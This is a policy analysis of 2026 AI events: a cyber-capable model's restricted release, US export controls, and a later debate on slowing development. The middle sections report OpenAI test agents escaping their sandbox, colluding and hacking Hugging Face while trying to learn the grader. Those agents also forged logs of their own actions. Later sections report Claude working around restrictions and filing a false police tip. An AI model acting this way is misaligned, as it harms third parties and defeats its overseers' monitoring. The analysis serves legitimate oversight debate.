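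### What Mythos Preview found

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another went undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have since fixed all of these flaws.

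Anthropic worried more about the model exploiting flaws than about it finding them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a main reason for restricting access to Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine these into a complete operation. Defenders also build test attacks to learn which flaws matter, but this ability saves attackers much more work than it saves defenders.

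The British government's testers broadly confirmed the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" and reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The danger in April was therefore probably greatest for organisations with weak defences, such as small hospitals and local utilities.

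### A head start for defenders

Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to build similar models before long. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

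A head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3, the Chinese open model, could also build complete attack tools.

Restricting access also left Anthropic free to widen it later, whereas a company can't undo what people have already done with a hosted model. In October it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. The drawback of starting narrowly was that defenders outside the programme had to wait.

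### What the year's figures imply

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 in the public catalogue of software flaws by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with its count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing.

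VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's flaws, or about 0.5%. That count probably understates Glasswing's work, because flaws often enter the catalogue only after they are fixed. Even so, most of the increase came from people using other tools, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by restricting one model.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, but the total number of recorded flaws doubled, so the number exploited also roughly doubled.

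| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 |
| Number exploited, at 1.4% | About 670 | About 1,400 |
| Share exploited if attackers had ignored all the extra flaws | 1.4% | 0.7% |

If people keep recording flaws at the same pace, they will record about 115,000 in 2026, and attackers will have exploited about 1,600 of them. The constant share of exploited flaws is bad news, as the last row shows, because it would have fallen by half if AI had found only obscure flaws of no use to attackers.

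Harm doesn't necessarily double when the number of exploited flaws doubles, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. AI also didn't create most of these flaws, and attackers may have been using some of them before anyone recorded them.

Some evidence suggests that AI helped defenders first. In July, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported a slightly lower exploitation rate for flaws that AI had discovered, and a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. That rate could rise, though, because newly recorded flaws have had less time to attract attackers. By the end of September, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as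 well as discovery.

Repairing flaws can take much longer than finding them. If a model found 5,000 flaws and the software's maintainers repaired one a day, the repairs would take almost 14 years.

A real backlog would probably shrink faster, since large companies can repair their own products quickly and maintainers can use AI to write repairs. Maintainers also don't need to fix everything at once, because attackers use only about one flaw in 70, though it is hard to know which one. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that severity scores are not enough to decide this, and that security teams also need to know which flaws attackers are using, which of their systems are exposed, and what a failure would cost the business.

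### What a repair can and cannot undo

A software flaw is one of the most reversible problems in technology, because one engineer can write a repair that millions of people can install at almost no cost. But a repair only prevents future attacks. If a thief has already copied a hospital's records, the hospital can fix the flaw but has no way to recover every copy, because the thief can easily make more.

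Victims can make some stolen data useless, for example by cancelling a card number or changing a password, but they can't change a medical diagnosis. After an attack that shuts systems down, a hospital can restore its computers from backups, but a patient who needed surgery that day may not recover.

The amount of irreversible harm therefore depends largely on how long a flaw stays unrepaired after an attacker could find it. AI shortens the time attackers need, and it helps defenders only if they can also repair flaws faster. Small organisations without security staff are likely to fall behind.

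The losses could be severe without any single disaster. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, though it acknowledges that the figure is hard to estimate. A 1% rise would add $5 billion, five times the damage threshold in California's SB 53, but if that damage came from thousands of smaller attacks, it would not meet the threshold.

### An executive order that rules out licensing

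Mythos Preview made some American officials consider stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June.

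The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

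None of this is compulsory. Section 3(c) states that the section doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate repairs, and it tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this cooperation with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

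Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences through this order, because the order doesn't rely on any statute that would allow them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found that authority in export law.

### Three days from release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

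At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

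The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that they were also legally new, because Lutnick had stretched laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

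### The government's evidence and Anthropic's reply

The government did not publish the letter, and two news agencies that saw it describe it differently. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws on technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (iTnews), a Reuters report, says he warned that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the danger that the law covers but gave no evidence that it was present.

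Anthropic replied publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

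The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, as Amodei had proposed that month, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process.

Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described a report in which Amazon researchers showed how they got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

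If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published a competing analysis. Officials might also have worried more broadly that a method that works for a harmless task could later work for a dangerous one. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a far-reaching jailbreak eventually. But the same worry applies to every other developer's models, so it doesn't explain why officials singled out these two.

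Four House members, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on this point in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what facts supported the finding, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

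Export law was also a poor fit for the problem Anthropic describes. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a Russian spy, but the letter restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans, including any who knew the jailbreak.

### How the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The version with fewer safeguards so returned first, to users the government trusted. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

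In between, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought well even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

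The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it still requires, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion. None of the criteria measures whether the harm can be reversed, so a jailbreak that helps people steal medical records could score the same as one that helps them take a website offline for an afternoon.

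### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, the company offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

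Officials approved a broad release on 8 July, and the models became public the next day, 13 days after the limited launch. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update*, notes that the release came weeks before the administration had finished the voluntary framework. The government did not publicly invoke any law against OpenAI. The company complied with a request, two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor.

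### What a quick withdrawal is worth

Within hours, Anthropic switched off a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it switched the model back on once officials agreed. It could not have done either if it had published the model's weights. A mistaken withdrawal is also largely reversible, so a government can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent ban.

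The earlier worked example, with a benefit of 10 per period and a possible irreversible harm of 300, shows how much weaker the case for a short withdrawal can be than the case for never releasing a system. Never releasing that system made sense only if the chance of harm was above about 6.5%. If a period lasts a year, an 18-day withdrawal gives up about 0.5 of benefit, so it is worthwhile if it has even a 1-in-600 chance of preventing the harm.

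That low bar helps Lutnick's case less than it seems to, because the case depends on how likely the withdrawal is to prevent the harm. If attackers could get the same help from Haiku 4.5 or a downloaded model, removing Fable 5 would prevent almost nothing, however severe the possible attack. A government that withdraws a model on weak evidence should therefore at least have testers compare the model with the alternatives, which they can do in days.

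Withdrawing the models also did harm that nobody could fully reverse. Defenders lost Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Any flaw defenders would have found with the model in those weeks stayed unfixed for longer. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies here, since officials risked harm whether they left the models available or withdrew them.

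### Whether the result is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system for AI models (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, October 2026). In an August essay for the think tank, he writes that several steps created this system only in combination, because the controls on Anthropic became an implicit threat to any developer that refused a request. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

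Others had reached the same conclusion earlier. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval regime in practice. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

The administration says it has no such system. The order is voluntary and disclaims licensing, the letter to Anthropic concerned foreign military intelligence, and OpenAI agreed to a request. This is mostly correct as a description of the law, since no general rule requires an American company to get approval before releasing a model to Americans.

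It is less convincing as a description of what happened. Between 26 June and 8 July, OpenAI had a model it wanted to release to everyone but waited until officials agreed, much as it would have under an approval regime. It is harder to judge from two companies in one summer whether this has become a permanent system. According to the Axios report that Techdirt quotes, the administration finished its framework in August but did not plan to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

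The secrecy matters because informal approval lacks the protections that a licensing law could provide, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Conner worries that a president could favour one company over another. He notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, though he accepts that the action against its models may have been legitimate. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico (as quoted by PYMNTS) that officials had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system".

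Officials who opposed rules made in advance still acted before any known harm, on evidence they did not publish. This weakens the claim that a government can avoid early intervention by declining to legislate for it. It also gives developers who dislike licensing a reason to want some of it in law. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government discloses its reasons and the developer can challenge them in court. Such a law would keep the main advantage of a hosted model, that a company can withdraw it in hours, and make officials' mistakes easier to correct.

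## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models left an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain test answers. The dispute over Fable 5 was about what customers might do with a model on sale, but the model that carried out most of this intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. An approval regime for releases would not have stopped the intrusion, because it happened during the kind of test that such a regime requires.

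### What the agents reached

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from trying. It launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 that exchanged messages without permission and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety groups. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* puts the number of collaborating agents higher, in the thousands.

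On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes a larger intrusion. Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The two reports are compatible, since Hugging Face was still investigating when it published the first.

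Accounts of the motive differ more. OpenAI says a main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues found the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. The agents believed the grader would check how each of them had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

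### Almost eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at about this time, an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, which OpenAI then repairs |
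| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects them with the attack, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

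Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through AI-assisted monitoring, but did not know whose agents were behind it. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, reports that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. OpenAI's alarm, which concerned suspicious activity inside its own network, came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 54 days after they first reached the internet without permission. Investigators connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

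Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. But its technical report says that the staff who responded on 27 June had already traced the activity to an improvised message board. Some employees therefore knew about the message board two weeks before the attack, but this information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Outsiders have not checked this part of OpenAI's account. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

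### What the companies could repair

Hugging Face fixed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, citing a Cloud Security Alliance study, reports that the company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from the hacking test across the company's systems, and staff could not always tell that code from real attack tools, so they rebuilt whatever was in doubt. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding a research cluster.

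Most of the damage could therefore be undone, but only with considerable work. The exception is some private data that agents placed in public Hugging Face datasets, where others may have copied it.

### A contained accident or a late discovery

People who prefer reacting to harm can reasonably call this a success. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, and it and OpenAI repaired most of the damage. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found the attack noisy and stoppable. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

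Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denies that the system ran amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The agents' reasoning supports him. Some wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway, while others refused to take part.

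The assigned goal is also little reassurance, because it means a model can do serious damage without any hostile aim, just by persisting with a job. The simulated commands are more reassuring, but that restraint came from the agents, not from OpenAI's controls, which had already failed.

On the more worrying reading, the most important fact is how late OpenAI learned of the attack. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours, but OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. Cotra told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

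### What one incident can show about worse ones

The attack shows that such failures can happen outside a laboratory exercise, but not how often they will. The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent, and its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The 700 attacking agents also encouraged and instructed one another, so they should not be counted as 700 independent failures.

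OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. However, developers run agents so many times that even a low rate could produce many attacks. For example, if an agent attacked other systems in one run in 100 without these protections and one in 10,000 with them, a million protected runs would still produce about 100 attacks.

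Other cases make it unlikely that this was an isolated event. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. These incidents are better evidence that agents will break rules again than that they will cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also require an agent to do something much more harmful than stealing test data, and to do it before anyone could intervene.

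The evidence about how quickly developers notice a failure is stronger. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If staff had then stopped the test, Hugging Face would have had nothing to repair. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this attack, so it may not detect new kinds of behaviour as early.

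Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents researched how to forge or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained some forged entries. The forgeries were small, and the investigators still reconstructed much of what happened. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. If future agents forge records more skilfully, developers could lose the evidence they need to find and correct a failure.

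### Whether state law required a report

Bailey writes that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) are less certain, writing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reporting was "arguably" not required. They say all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. New York's law was not yet in force in July, so it could not have required a report.

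SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require deaths, injuries or very large damage, none of which occurred in this intrusion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

| Condition | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason for doubt |
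|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents forged records of their actions | They mainly wanted to fool the test's grader, which may not count as monitoring |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets | OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards |
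| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control | Nobody was hurt, and the damage was limited |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. The first condition also looks easier to meet than it did in July, when Arnold and Llerena noted that outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of forgery appeared 16 days after Snow spoke. The third condition is still the hardest to meet, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report.

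Even a compulsory report would have revealed little. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the report is exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI voluntarily published far more, but voluntary disclosure has gaps. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

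They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, including incidents involving unreleased models, and would allow more time for non-urgent cases. This would give legislators the kind of evidence that supporters of disclosure promised, and would be much less burdensome than requiring approval for every model.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought the request might also hinder competitors. Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill's yearly audits could easily have missed eight weeks of warnings, though an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI monitored its hacking tests less closely than its products. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that he did not regret doing so and would prefer a federal institute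 to regulate how companies train such models.

Scholars were still discussing the government's role in November, when they met to talk about the attack at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). Cotra wants rules that governments enforce uniformly, so that no company's models have a motive to cheat on tests.

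### Who could hold OpenAI responsible

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that deliberately did the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That law mostly targets intentional break-ins. OpenAI says no human directed the attack. If that is true, a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict the company even if its precautions were poor.

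A civil lawsuit would be easier. By Shavell's conditions, Hugging Face is close to an ideal claimant, because it knows who harmed it and OpenAI could pay. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, decided not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked instead for $100 million of computing power and "radical transparency", including complete records of the models' activity. Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. On 31 July, Estado de Minas' *CEO da Hugging Face pede que OpenAI assuma responsabilidade por ciberataque* (2026) reported that Delangue had called on OpenAI to take responsibility.

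OpenAI later showed the METR and Redwood investigators more than 1,000 full transcripts, but let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Delangue's choice also shows a practical weakness in using punitive damages for near misses, because a victim may prefer a private settlement or a good relationship with the developer to a lawsuit.

State attorneys general have turned to consumer protection law, as they did over ChatGPT's safety for children. A coalition of 15 states (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*) told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena, and California's attorney general announced an investigation.

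Consumer law does not fit this case well. Pennsylvania said in its statement that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says only a few of its own staff used it. The states may be able to show that OpenAI misled customers about its safety practices in general, but the harm to Hugging Face did not come from buying the model.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the prototype, locked away its weights and paused some training of the models it planned to release next. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June and the alert had counted as serious enough,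 anyone who wanted the test to continue would have had to show that the alarm was false.

OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

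These changes support the view that companies learn from harm, and OpenAI made them even though they set back its own research considerably. They also show a developer becoming more cautious before release, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for it to hurt anyone outside the company. But OpenAI could learn this way only because it and Hugging Face could repair the damage from its first serious accident.

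### Anthropic's false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed smaller failures. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

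In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The harm was tiny compared with that from the attack on Hugging Face, but the delay was several times longer. Developers can't prevent such failures by watching only their most capable models, since Haiku 4.5 is not one of them. If the police had believed the tip, they could have questioned or arrested an innocent person weeks before Anthropic found out that its model had made up the tip.

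## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In June 2026 Amodei asked for compulsory testing before release. By September, partly because of the intrusion into Hugging Face, he also wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk backed him the same day, 12 September. Sacks answered that the companies were free to slow down and should stop asking for favours in return. The dispute was partly about timing. If AI improves fast enough, courts and legislatures may still be dealing with one harm when a much worse one arrives.

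### Why Amodei wants companies to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is convinced that safety work can no longer keep up, but he does not ask anyone to stop developing AI. He accepts that delay has a downside because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

The first was the speed of progress. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. He grants that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears agents that are equally willing to break rules and much more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions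 of dollars of damage.

From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models are gaining abilities faster than researchers are learning to control them.
2. A failure by more capable agents could do catastrophic damage.
3. Extra time would help, because today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.
4. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.
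5. Companies therefore need outside evaluators, then common limits within democracies, then an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

The third step explains why he did not support the calls for a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with bacteria. This is the logic of option value, in which waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, though nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. Pacing would also avoid part of Gans's objection to delay, since companies would keep selling their existing models and learning from how people use them.

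Much of the urgency comes from the forecast about the botnet, which is unusually easy to check because its 6-to-12-month deadline falls between March and September 2027. The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports the forecast. The agents moved quickly and worked together, but most of their actions failed and Hugging Face noticed them within days. To take over the internet, agents would have to be far better at hiding, or fast enough to succeed even if they were noticed.

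### How much time a lead over China buys

Amodei says in his September essay that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as reasoning that if China led, its developers would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those, China could dominate democracies militarily.

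American companies can use up their lead over Chinese companies only once. Suppose they are six months ahead and both countries are improving at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese don't, the lead is gone after 12 months, and the Americans have gained six months of extra time, less than the year or two Amodei wants.

To get that much, Amodei needs China to slow down as well. In November he proposed to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China, block its remote use of foreign data centres, guard American model weights and research secrets, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. He also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China. These aims conflict, since a country that is losing access to chips has less reason to cooperate. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold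 War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry reacted angrily. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who think both American camps mainly want to contain China. Some cooperation has still been possible. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

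Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what a Chinese "lead" would consist of. He argues that a country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and energy to build drones. He also cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. If so, a longer American lead could give researchers more time to work on safety but also raise the risk of war.

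### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reports that he also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

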